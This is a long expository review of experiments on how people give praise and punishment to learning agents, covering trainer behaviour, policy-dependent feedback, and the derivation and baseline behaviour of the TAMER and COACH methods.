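In Experiment 1a, 39 people watched 24 dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move on the grid. After each move, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up the feedback around a loop of six moves: two up the path, one right along the top, two down through the garden, and one left to the start. Four of these moves are correct and two are incorrect, so a trainer who gave +1 for each correct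 move and −1 for each incorrect one would give the loop a total of +2. The participants' average total was +1.20.

These sums assume that a scolding and a praise are equal and opposite, which might not be true for a dog, so Ho and colleagues also asked the trainers what a dog would prefer. Of the 39 trainers, 32 thought a dog would choose two scoldings and three praises over nothing at all. Judging by the trainers' own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), which first reported this experiment, found only one person whose feedback followed the pattern that a reward-maximising learner needs.

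The slider mixed signals that look like incentives, such as a shock or a treat, with signals that look like comments, such as a scolding or praise, and people might have used the two kinds differently. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and another 40 used a scale of harsh scolding, scolding, praise and strong praise. The two groups gave feedback in much the same way, with 36 people in the first and 35 in the second producing a positive reward cycle.

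### Whether trainers adapt when a learner exploits them

These cycles could still be mistakes by people who meant their feedback as an incentive. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create them by accident. The trainers in Experiment 1 also never saw a dog exploit a cycle. Someone who meant to set incentives might notice the problem once a dog did this, and fix it.

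Experiment 3 had three versions, each with 180 people. Each person trained a single learner for ten "days" of up to ten steps each. The learner was one of two action-signalling types or one of four reward-maximising types. Two of the reward-maximising types learned by trial and error, and the other two planned ahead with a correct map of the grid. In Experiment 3a, the learner was a dog that made a random move one time in five. In 3b, the dog made no random moves, so trainers could see more directly what the dog had learned. In 3c, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

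All six learners could in principle have mastered the task. In Ho and colleagues' simulations for Experiment 3a, they all eventually succeeded with an artificial trainer that gave a high reward for entering the house, gave nothing for the steps leading up to it, and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards. An artificial trainer that rewarded every correct step worked mainly with the action-signalling learners.

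The human trainers' results resembled those of the second artificial trainer. In all three versions, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but were much better at getting learners to finish when those learners treated feedback as a comment on the action. Reward-maximising learners tended to wander along the path collecting praise. In 3a, the dogs that could plan did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that earned praise.

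The trainers did not correct for this. Their rewards for correct steps before the last fell by only about 0.01 to 0.03 a day, on a scale from −1 to +1, and fell no faster when the learner was exploiting the rewards. In 3a, people gave slightly larger rewards to the dogs that planned than to those that learned by trial and error. In 3b, people training reward-maximising dogs gave larger rewards for steps closer to the house, which if anything made the problem worse. In 3c, feedback did not differ detectably between the kinds of learner.

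This is strong evidence that people do not naturally design their feedback as a system of incentives, but weaker evidence that they consciously intend a message. Trainers may not be able to work out in ten short days why a dog keeps turning round at the door, and those who do may still not know how to stop it. A learner that adds up feedback over time will learn the wrong behavior whether or not the trainer intends a message.

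Research on how people respond to feedback makes it more plausible that people use feedback to send a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it gets the message across. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that lessons often outlast the feedback. In their example, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for short, clear sentences, and Allen keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. If Allen wrote that way only to get praise, he should gradually stop once the praise stopped. Their explanation is that he took the praise as information about good writing. TAMER ignores silence, so what it has learned can similarly persist after the feedback stops.

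### Trainers who reward the place and not the move

Averages across all 39 trainers in Experiment 1a obscure differences between them. Ho and colleagues grouped the trainers by the similarity of their feedback and found two large clusters. In one, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. In the other, 16 people rewarded any move that ended on the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house, which Ho and colleagues call state training. The remaining eight people fell into smaller groups. The 2015 analysis measured similarity differently and put 17 people in each large cluster and five elsewhere, so the split does not depend much on the method.

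Most of the state trainers seem to have understood the task. Before it began, Ho and colleagues asked everyone to describe what the dog should learn, and 11 of the 16 state trainers mentioned going to the house.

TAMER relies on a link between approval and the target policy, and state training breaks it. Suppose the dog is on the path, one tile above the start. Moving up takes it towards the house, and moving down takes it back to the start. Both moves end on the path, so a state trainer gives +1 for each, and H(s, up) = H(s, down) = 1. TAMER's ordering condition requires the learned function to rank actions as H does, so here it must rank them equally, and a learner that satisfies the condition has no reason to go up. In practice, its predictions will never be exactly equal. If the trainer accidentally gives one move 0.98 and the other 1, that difference breaks the ordering condition and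 decides which way the dog walks.

More feedback can't solve this, because the tie is in the approval function itself. The argument from approval fails here at its last premise, that the most approved action in each state is the one the trainer wants.

Neither of the other two learners solves the problem. An action-signalling learner gets equal evidence that up and down are right. A reward-maximising learner does even worse than before, because it can step back and forth between two path tiles and earn +1 every time without receiving any negative feedback. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 10.

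A learner would do better if it recognised state training and took "good" to mean "you are allowed to be here". It would still have to find out where to go, perhaps from a larger reward for entering the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may be teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path". These trainers may also assume that a dog can tell path from garden and will apply what it learns about one tile to others of the same kind. Experiment 1 cannot separate these explanations, because each dog made only one move and no trainer reached a second lesson.

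State training would have done no harm in the original two-room flat. If Ana pressed "good" whenever the robot ended up in the warm room and "bad" whenever it ended up in the cold one, she would rank the actions correctly in both rooms. State training causes problems when there are several acceptable places and the robot has to move through them in the right order. A designer who tested TAMER only in the two-room flat would not discover which kind of trainer Ana was.

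### Feedback about what comes next

Some trainers use the signal as neither a reward nor a comment on the action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was a reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. Trainers used a mouse to send feedback between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that the message was about that object. The instructions called these messages feedback and told trainers they could not tell Sophie what to do.

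Many of them tried to do so anyway. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of their messages about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used. In interviews, many said they had been pointing out what she should use next. The clearest sign was the praise, described earlier, for objects she had not touched. Trainers who praised an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf in front of Sophie can only have meant that she should pick it up.

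A person may also press the same button to say "good" about an action still to come, and a learner that can recognise this third meaning can use it. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to take guidance, and in a second study its learning improved significantly on several measures.

Trainers also used feedback to encourage Sophie. On average, 69.8 per cent of their signals were positive. Most trainers already gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of the session, well before she was behaving correctly, so her improvement does not fully explain the bias. Several said they believed she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that negative feedback may have seemed pointless because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

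The harm done by encouragement depends on the learner. Suppose Ana adds 0.6 to every signal in the corridor to encourage the robot, so that entering the warm room gets +1.6 and turning back gets +0.1. TAMER still ranks the two moves correctly. A reward-maximising robot gains even more by pacing. A robot that treats feedback as a comment on the action takes each +0.1 as slight evidence that turning back is right, which multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.2. One such signal has little effect, but the effects accumulate if the robot turns back often.

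### What trainers expect of the learner

Reward-maximising learners may have done poorly because trainers expect a learner to reason about what they mean, or only because trainers expect it not to think far ahead. Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learners reasoned about what trainers meant and also did not think far ahead, so Experiment 3 does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, compared an action-signalling dog with reward-maximising dogs that had different discount factors. Each dog lived on a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end, and started on the tile next to home. Trainers had to teach it to go right from every tile, so they first had to coax it left to give it practice. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher,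 who always picks the best signal, could teach all these dogs equally fast, in 11 steps on average, so any differences in the results must come from how people teach.

| Learner | Share of dogs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0 | 56% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.1 | 51% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.45 | 42% |
| Action-signalling | 35% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.9 | 28% |

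The dog that considered only the next signal, as TAMER does, was the easiest to teach. It did significantly better than the action-signalling dog, although neither looks ahead. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly each dog can revise what it has learned. The dog with γ = 0 replaced 90 per cent of its old estimate with each new signal, so after ten full rewards for a move, one full punishment would take its estimate from about 1 to −0.8. An action-signalling dog that had heard "good" ten times would need to hear "bad" eleven times to reverse its judgement. Slow revision was a serious handicap in this task because trainers had to undo their own early lessons about going left.

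A longer version of the study, under the same title, supports this explanation by showing that looking one step ahead was not enough. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a dog that looked only one step ahead but averaged all its past feedback. About 26 per cent of these dogs learned the task, compared with about half of those with γ = 0 and a fast learning rate.

These results qualify Ho and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. People's feedback does not suit a learner that adds up rewards far into the future, but a learner may not need Bayesian inference about target policies to do well. Chuang and colleagues caution that their task and participants differed from those in the earlier study. Their trainers could also see the dog's preferences on a "brain scanner", which real trainers cannot do.

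That display may explain why trainers adapted here and not in Ho and colleagues' Experiment 3. In the 2020 version, Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's feedback for each move. None of the simulated dogs trained on the shuffled feedback learned the task, so the trainers must have been changing their signals in useful ways as the dog learned. Sophie's trainers adjusted too. Many stopped clicking on objects when it seemed to have no effect, and the trainers gave more feedback over the session, which Thomaz and colleagues attribute to a growing sense that the feedback was working.

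People therefore choose their signals partly according to how they expect the learner to interpret them, and they revise this expectation when they can see that it is wrong. If Ana thinks the robot treats a button press as a comment on its last move, she will press the button when it reaches the corridor. If she thinks the robot tries to collect as many presses as possible, she may save them for the warm room. Her silence in the corridor would then not mean that the robot had done anything wrong, and interpreting it correctly would require knowing how Ana thought the robot used her feedback.

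## Whether feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving

The argument from approval holds only if the trainer's feedback is a stable function of state and action. This condition fails if feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that people respond differently to the same action depending on how the learner has been behaving.

Professional animal trainers give policy-dependent feedback on purpose. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which introduced COACH, notes that trainers learn to reward a good action less as the animal adopts it. Trainers also learn to praise a mediocre action while it counts as progress and punish it once the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether untrained people give feedback in a similar way.

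### The virtual dog experiment

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told people that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided green.

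Each person watched three episodes and gave feedback after every step on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. The dog's moves followed a script, so the feedback did not affect them. In the first two episodes, one group saw a bad dog (the improving condition), another saw an alright dog (steady), and the third saw a good dog (degrading). In the last episode, every dog took the alright route.

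MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three groups' feedback on the first step of the last episode. Everyone saw the same step from the same tile, so a fixed approval function predicts the same feedback in each group, apart from chance differences.

| Condition | First two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
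| Degrading | good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The three groups differed (p < 0.01). After correction for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from both the steady and degrading groups (p < 0.01 for each), which did not differ significantly from each other. This is strong evidence against a fixed approval function.

The evidence that the improving dog's average feedback was above zero is weaker. The test was one-sided (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05), and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The trainers in this group also disagreed. If half of them gave 24 or more and the mean was 9.8, the other half must have averaged about −4 or less, so some trainers punished the detour even when the dog had just stopped walking on the green tiles. Average feedback was below zero in the steady group (Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided) and the degrading group (Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided).

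MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part. A rough calculation from the means, standard deviations and test statistics suggests 15 to 20 in each group, which is small.

### How well the advantage explains the feedback

COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 5 and the good route 10. The alright route has an advantage of 5 − 0 = 5 for a dog that has been taking the bad route, 5 − 5 = 0 for one that always takes the alright route, and 5 − 10 = −5 for one that has been taking the good route. Trainers who gave feedback this way would praise the dog that improved, give no feedback to the one that stayed the same and scold the one that got worse.

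The steady dog does not fit this pattern, because the feedback it received was clearly below zero and was the harshest of the three on average. With about 20 people in each group, the degrading dog's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points harsher to 22 points milder than the steady dog's, so we cannot tell which dog people really punished more.

The results don't fit well with the idea that people are just stern and give the advantage minus some constant. Feedback differs by 28 points between the improving and steady groups, while the advantage differs by 5. The advantage falls by another 5 for the degrading dog, which should therefore have received about −46 instead of −10.8. The prediction would be closer if trainers thought the alright route was nearly as good as the best one, but then it is hard to see why they scolded the steady dog.

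A mixed baseline is more plausible. Trainers may compare an action partly with what the dog has been doing and partly with what they want or expect from it. Suppose the baseline gives a weight of 60 per cent to the dog's previous route and 40 per cent to the good route. The calculation is then:

- Improving: the baseline is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the alright route scores +1.
- Steady: the baseline is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so it scores −2.
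- Degrading: the baseline is 10, so it scores −5.

The signs now match the averages in all three groups. The model still predicts harsher feedback for the degrading dog than for the steady one, but the slider may have hidden this difference. When Ho and colleagues used a similar slider in their Experiment 1a, 79 per cent of responses fell very close to one of its five marked points. If the marks in the 2017 experiment were also evenly spaced, scolding was at −25 and praise at 25, close to the medians of −23.5 and 24. Many trainers may have chosen "scold" or "praise" according to whether the dog met their standard, and their ratings would then be a poor measure of how far it fell short.

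We chose the 60 per cent weight after seeing the results, so the three averages cannot confirm this model, nor can they separate the effects of its parts. The labels "bad", "alright" and "good" reminded everyone that a dog could do better than alright. The steady group had also watched the dog take the same detour twice, and anyone who had already scolded it may have been punishing it for not listening.

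An older experiment suggests that a description can shift feedback even when the trainer has seen no behaviour. In *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation*, Weiner and Kukla (1970) asked 20 male students to play the part of a schoolteacher. They told the students whether each pupil had ability and had made an effort, and how the pupil's exam had gone. The students could give up to five gold stars as a reward or up to five red stars as a punishment. According to Weiner's summary in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), effort and outcome had the most influence, but the largest rewards went to pupils of low ability who tried hard and succeeded, and the harshest punishments to able pupils who made no effort and failed.

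### Foresight also makes feedback depend on the learner

Feedback can depend on the learner's policy even if the trainer has no baseline. TAMER relies on trainers to judge an action by where it will lead, which depends on what the learner does next. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes human feedback as similar to a noisy sample of the long-run return, given the trainer's possibly mistaken expectations of what the learner will do later.

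In Ana's flat, crossing from the cold room is worth 8 if the robot then settles in the warm room, and waiting a moment before crossing is worth 7.2. A robot that always goes back and forth gets a reward of −1 for each crossing, so with γ = 0.9, its future is worth −10 from either room. Crossing now is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, while waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9. If Ana expects the robot to keep going back and forth, she should prefer it to wait, although her reward function has not changed.

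A TAMER agent that learned this ranking would stay in the cold room, because it would have learned from accurate feedback about a habit it no longer had. Ana's foresight makes one-step learning possible, but it also makes her approval change as the robot's behavior changes, unless she judges each action as if the robot would behave perfectly from then on.

For a dog that has been walking across the green tiles, a step to the left is progress only if the dog goes on to walk around them. If it turns back and crosses them again, the step was wasted. Trainers who praised the step were probably treating it as a sign that the dog had changed its route.

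### Whether trainers can tell how good the learner is

A trainer who judges an action against the learner's usual behaviour has to know that behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainer cannot observe the learner's policy directly and has to estimate it by watching what the learner does. In Experiment 2, Ho and colleagues tested how well people do this.

In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog for eight "days" to follow a garden path to a house. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it got. It did badly for two days, made fewer mistakes over the next three, and was perfect on days six and seven. All the trainers thought the dog had responded to them at least a little, and all rated themselves above the middle of the scale as trainers. Experiment 2b used 41 people and a longer schedule, with seven perfect days in a row.

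After each day, the trainers rated the dog's ability. Their ratings correlated strongly with its programmed ability (on average, 0.95 in Experiment 2a and 0.93 in 2b). They were much worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.44 and 0.49). Ho and colleagues suggest that people need to see more of a learner's actions to judge improvement. It also requires comparing two estimates of ability, each with its own error.

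So people have the information that policy-dependent feedback requires, at least for a dog on a nine-tile grid. But a high correlation shows only that the ratings rose and fell with the dog's ability. A trainer who rated the dog 20 points too low every day could still have a correlation of 1, and would praise it for ordinary performance.

### Tapering and fatigue

Earlier studies had often found that trainers give less feedback as the learner improves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which extended COACH to neural networks, describes the same pattern, with trainers becoming less and less likely to reward correct behaviour once the agent has settled into it. This is what we would expect if feedback follows the advantage, because the best action's advantage approaches zero as its probability approaches 1.

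The trainers in Experiment 2 reduced their rewards over time, but only partly. In Experiment 2a, the reward for a correct step before the last one fell by about 0.03 a day, on a scale from −1 to 1, and was still about 0.65 on the final day. In Experiment 2b, it fell by about 0.05 a day and was still about 0.43 on day 12, after a week of perfect behaviour. If trainers were reporting the advantage, they would have given no reward by then.

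The timing does not fit the advantage well either. The dog was no better after seven perfect days than after two, yet the rewards were lower. The advantage stops changing once the policy stops changing, so something else must have reduced the rewards. Perhaps the trainers took several days to believe that the dog had learned the task, or perhaps they got bored.

Tapering also weakened the positive reward cycles that Ho and colleagues found in Experiment 1. Near the end of each version of Experiment 2, the dog walked the same six-move loop through the garden. The feedback it received for the loop totaled 0.67 in Experiment 2a and 0.19 in Experiment 2b, which was not significantly different from zero. The average total in Experiment 1a was 1.20.

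MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain tapering. It cannot easily explain their dog experiment, because everyone had watched the same number of episodes, and a tired trainer would give weaker feedback instead of switching from scolding to praise. Fatigue is a more plausible explanation in Ho and colleagues' Experiment 2, which was longer, although they had promised trainers a bonus based on how well the dog later did by itself.

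Two experiments by Knox and colleagues in 2012 bear on this question. Both used TAMER agents that played Tetris. In one, 27 students knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed that they were only critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback equally often throughout, contrary to the researchers' main hypothesis that the students who knew they were teaching would give much less once the agent played reasonably well. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" between the groups by more than four to one.

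Critics who think their feedback isn't being used have no reason to stop giving it once the agent has learned the task. If feedback tapered off among both critics and teachers, the two groups therefore probably had a common reason. Both may have got tired, or both may have judged each move against the agent's recent play.

In the other experiment, the agent deliberately chose worse moves when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. If trainers give less feedback because the agent is doing well, bad moves should prompt more of it, whereas a tired trainer may not respond. Knox and colleagues compared these agents with agents that always played their best-rated move, and with agents that misbehaved on a schedule copied from another trainer's session. Across all the trainers, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly among these conditions.

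Among trainers whose agents had learned to play well, for whom a bad move would have stood out, agents that reacted to silence did seem to get more feedback than agents that always played their best move. But the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), the comparison was between 10 people and 16, and the researchers had chosen these people by their results. This is weak support for the idea that trainers respond to a drop in performance. The experiment also measured how often people gave feedback, not whether they praised or punished the same move.

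### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the dog experiment since 2017. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the original paper for the claim that trainers judge improvement relative to the learner's current behaviour. The experiment does not fully support that claim, since the feedback for the steady dog contradicts the simplest version of it.

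The closest later study concerns physical corrections rather than praise or punishment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they thought they needed to. Without corrections, a competent robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of the 64 trials and an incompetent one in 25 per cent.

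| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 3% | 11% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 10% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot and give it more leeway. They suggest instead that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. When the arm's movements were efficient or easy to interpret, people also stepped in earlier with the competent robot, and at smaller signs of error.

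Fatigue does not seem to explain the missed corrections. The incompetent robot needed correcting on 48 trials and the competent one on only 16, but people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, and fatigue should have had the opposite effect. The study is small, with ten people in each of six conditions. Its analysis of timing treated every trial as independent, which may have made those results look more certain than they are.

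The results fit a mixed baseline better than a pure comparison with past behaviour. People still corrected nearly nine in ten of the incompetent robot's failures, although failing was normal for it. They seem to have judged the robot mostly against the target, and to have raised or lowered that standard according to the robot's record.

### What a moving baseline does to a fixed approval function

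Suppose the trainer's feedback at time t is f = v(a) − b, where v(a) is the action's value to the trainer and b is the baseline at time t. At first, a dog does nothing of value and the baseline is 0. It then discovers the alright route, worth 5, and the trainer gives it +5. Later, the dog is doing well and the baseline has risen to 8. When it takes the good route, worth 10, it gets only +2. A learner that fits one fixed number to each route predicts 5 for the alright route and 2 for the good one, so it chooses the worse route.

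Feedback on the alright route under the new baseline would lower that route's average, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the dog takes the alright route ten times early on, for +5 each time. In its next ten runs, it takes the good route six times, for +2 each, and the alright route four times, for 5 − 8 = −3 each. The alright route's average is then (10 × 5 − 4 × 3)/14 ≈ 2.7, still above the good route's average of 2.

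In general, the average feedback for an action is its value minus the average baseline at the times when the learner tried it. The learner therefore ranks the better of two actions lower if its average baseline exceeds the other's by more than its value does. In the example, the average baseline was 8 for the good route and 4 × 8/14 ≈ 2.3 for the alright one. This difference of 5.7 is larger than the difference of 5 in the routes' values.

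This error consistently favours old habits, because an improving learner tends to discover its better actions later, when the trainer's standards are higher. It therefore does not average out like random noise. Three more runs along the alright route, at −3 each, would bring that route's average down to 1.7 and correct the ranking, but only if the trainer is still watching.

Without a feedback model, the learner cannot tell that something has gone wrong. An early +5 for one route and a later +2 for another could come from a trainer who prefers the second route but has raised their standards, or from one who prefers the first and has kept the same standards. Both explanations fit the feedback equally well, and if the learner never returns to the first route, more feedback on the second cannot decide between them. This resembles the ambiguity between planners and rewards, with the trainer's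 baseline in place of the planner.

We could still treat Ana's feedback as a fixed function if we made the robot's past behaviour part of the state. Her response to a crossing could then depend on whether the robot usually sits still or usually crosses, but would be stable in each case. However, the robot would need examples of every action under every pattern of past behaviour, as well as information about which parts of its behaviour Ana had noticed. With a limited number of button presses, it would also need an assumption about how these responses are related, which is a feedback model.

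### Comparing feedback given close together

A more practical reply, used in Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE, is to compare only feedback given close together, so that the baseline cancels. In the last ten runs above, the good route got +2 and the alright route −3. The difference is 5, which is the true difference in value, and it would be 5 with any baseline.

Each five-second window in Pref-GUIDE contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the whole range, the method counts them as a tie. It then trains a reward model to predict which of two short clips the trainer preferred.

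Ji and Chen's finding that people rated similar behaviour differently rests partly on nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart. Changing standards could explain this, but so could careless rating. In a further test, Ji and Chen drew the pairs from the whole session instead of from short windows, and the learners did worse. Carelessness should spoil distant pairs no more than nearby ones, so this result suggests that standards drift.

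To deal with carelessness, they fitted a separate reward model to each of the 50 trainers and had the models vote on each pair of clips. Learners trained on these votes did best in all three games, whether the feedback came from all 50 trainers or only the 15 with the best cognitive test scores. Voting worked here because everyone was teaching the same task. If the trainers had wanted different things, it would have produced a compromise that might have suited none of them.

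The learner can also link two windows, but only if they have a route in common. Suppose an early window contains the bad and alright routes, with feedback of 0 and +5, and a later window contains the alright and good routes, with −3 and +2. The learner can infer that the good route is worth 10 more than the bad one, although it never saw them judged by the same standard. If the dog instead switches from the alright route to the good one overnight and never goes back, no window contains both, and the ambiguity returns.

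The method also assumes that the trainer applies one standard to everything in a window. But Ho and colleagues' trainers gave smaller rewards for steps that the dog had mastered. Suppose Ana gives the robot +0.4 for its usual crossing, which no longer impresses her, and a moment later +0.6 to encourage a clumsy attempt at something new. The comparison then ranks the clumsy attempt above the usual crossing, however short the window is.

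The baseline may also differ between states. For a robot that already behaves perfectly, crossing from the cold room and staying in the warm room both have an advantage of zero. If Ana's feedback equals the advantage, comparing the two within five seconds gives a tie, even though crossing from the cold room is worth 8 and staying in the warm room is worth 10 under her own reward function.

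## COACH: treating feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER keeps a record of predicted approval, and old entries can mislead the learner when the trainer's standards change. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) keeps no such record and uses each piece of feedback to adjust the learner's policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues designed it for trainers whose feedback equals the advantage, but its basic update also works for many trainers who report something else.

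Celemin and Ruiz del Solar (2019) use the same acronym for an unrelated method, "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". It applies to continuous actions, such as setting a speed, and the trainer signals "more" or "less" instead of "good" or "bad". In *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), the size of each correction depends on how consistent the trainer has been in similar states. Corrections stay large if the trainer keeps asking for more speed on a bend, but shrink if "more" and "less" alternate. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a version with neural networks, D-COACH, which is easy to confuse with Deep COACH, the neural network version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method.

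### Deriving the update

An actor-critic algorithm combines an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. The actor uses this estimate to make the action more or less likely. In COACH, the trainer's feedback replaces the critic's estimate.

Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy π, and let J be the average discounted total that the policy earns under the trainer's own reward function. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest:

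∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a).

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s,a) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. The learner cannot calculate this sum, because it does not know Q. But it can sample the sum by acting. Since it takes common actions more often than rare ones, it divides by π(s,a) to compensate. After taking action a in state s and receiving feedback f, it makes the update

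Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a),

where α is the step size. If f equals Q(s,a) on average, the average update points along ∇J. The learner then climbs towards a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change can improve.

The trainer does not have to report Q itself. Suppose f = Q(s,a) − v(s), where v(s) is any baseline that is the same for every action in the state. The baseline's contribution to the average update in that state is

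−v(s) Σₐ π(s,a) × ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a) = −v(s) ∇ Σₐ π(s,a) = −v(s) ∇1 = 0.

The action probabilities add to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount, and a bonus shared by all the actions cancels out. Setting v(s) to V(s) turns the feedback into the advantage, but any other choice of v(s) gives the same average update.

COACH depends less on MacGlashan and colleagues' theory of feedback than it first appears, because its update needs only a baseline that applies equally to every action in a state. The advantage function did not fit their dog experiment well, since people scolded a dog whose behaviour had not changed. A baseline that mixes the dog's past behaviour with the trainer's target would still meet that requirement.

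### How praise for the same action turns into punishment

MacGlashan and colleagues use a three-action example to show how advantage feedback can guide a learner through intermediate stages. Suppose the actions have Q-values of 0, 5 and 10, which stay fixed as the learner's behaviour in this state changes. The learner takes its preferred action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time.

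| The learner's favourite | Average value V | Feedback on worst (0) | Feedback on middle (5) | Feedback on best (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

Feedback on the middle action goes from positive to negative once the learner can do better, and praise for the best action shrinks from 9.25 to 0.75 as the learner adopts it.

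Praising the middle action does not leave the learner stuck on it, at least on average. If each action has its own preference score, the average change in a score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. When the learner favours the worst action, this product is 0.05 × 4.25 ≈ 0.21 for the middle action and 0.05 × 9.25 ≈ 0.46 for the best, so the best action's score rises more than twice as fast.

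### How wrong the baseline can be

Suppose a learner is initially equally likely to take either of two actions, worth 10 and 0. Let θ be its preference for the better action, which it takes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). COACH's update adds α(1 − p)f to θ after the better action and subtracts αpf after the worse one, where f is the human's feedback and α is the learning rate. On average, θ therefore changes by αp(1 − p) times the difference between the feedback for the two actions.

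| Trainer's baseline | Feedback (better, worse) | Change in θ after the better action | Change in θ after the worse action | Average change | Average if feedback is only +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (balanced) | +5, −5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 12 (strict) | −2, −12 | −1 | +6 | +2.5 | 0 |
| −2 (generous) | +12, +2 | +6 | −1 | +2.5 | 0 |

(Changes are in multiples of α.)

The strict trainer scolds the learner for either action, but much more harshly for the worse one, so the average lesson is the same as the balanced trainer's. This works only if the learner receives the size of the feedback as well as its sign. If the interface cuts every signal to +1 or −1, the strict trainer gives −1 to both actions, the generous trainer gives +1 to both, and neither teaches the learner anything.

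A neutral option helps if the trainer uses it well. A strict trainer who stays silent after the better action and scolds the worse one gives feedback of 0 and −1, for an average change of 0.25. MacGlashan and colleagues instead let trainers press a button several times in quick succession and added up the presses. With a −1 button, the strict trainer would have to press twice for the better action and twelve times for the worse to convey the full difference.

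The baseline must also be the same for every action in a given state. If Ana scores her robot's usual crossing half a point lower because it no longer impresses her, but scores its other actions as before, the deduction does not cancel.

Even when the average update is right, the baseline affects what happens in a single training session. The strict and generous trainers in the table produce updates with the same average and the same variance, but when the learner happens to pick the worse action, the generous trainer's praise makes it more likely to do so again, while the strict trainer's scolding makes it less likely. The usual account, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a baseline changes only the variance of the updates, which leaves out this difference.

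Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found that this can leave a learner stuck on a worse action. They studied natural policy gradient, which is related to COACH's update but makes larger changes after unlikely actions. Their learner chose between actions worth 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, so both actions earned praise. Over 100 runs, 5, 14 or 22 per cent settled on the worse action, depending on the step size. They proved that with any fixed baseline below 0 there is some chance that the learner will choose the worse action for ever, while any baseline between 0 and 1 guarantees that it learns the better one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly argues that preventing early commitment may matter more than reducing variance.

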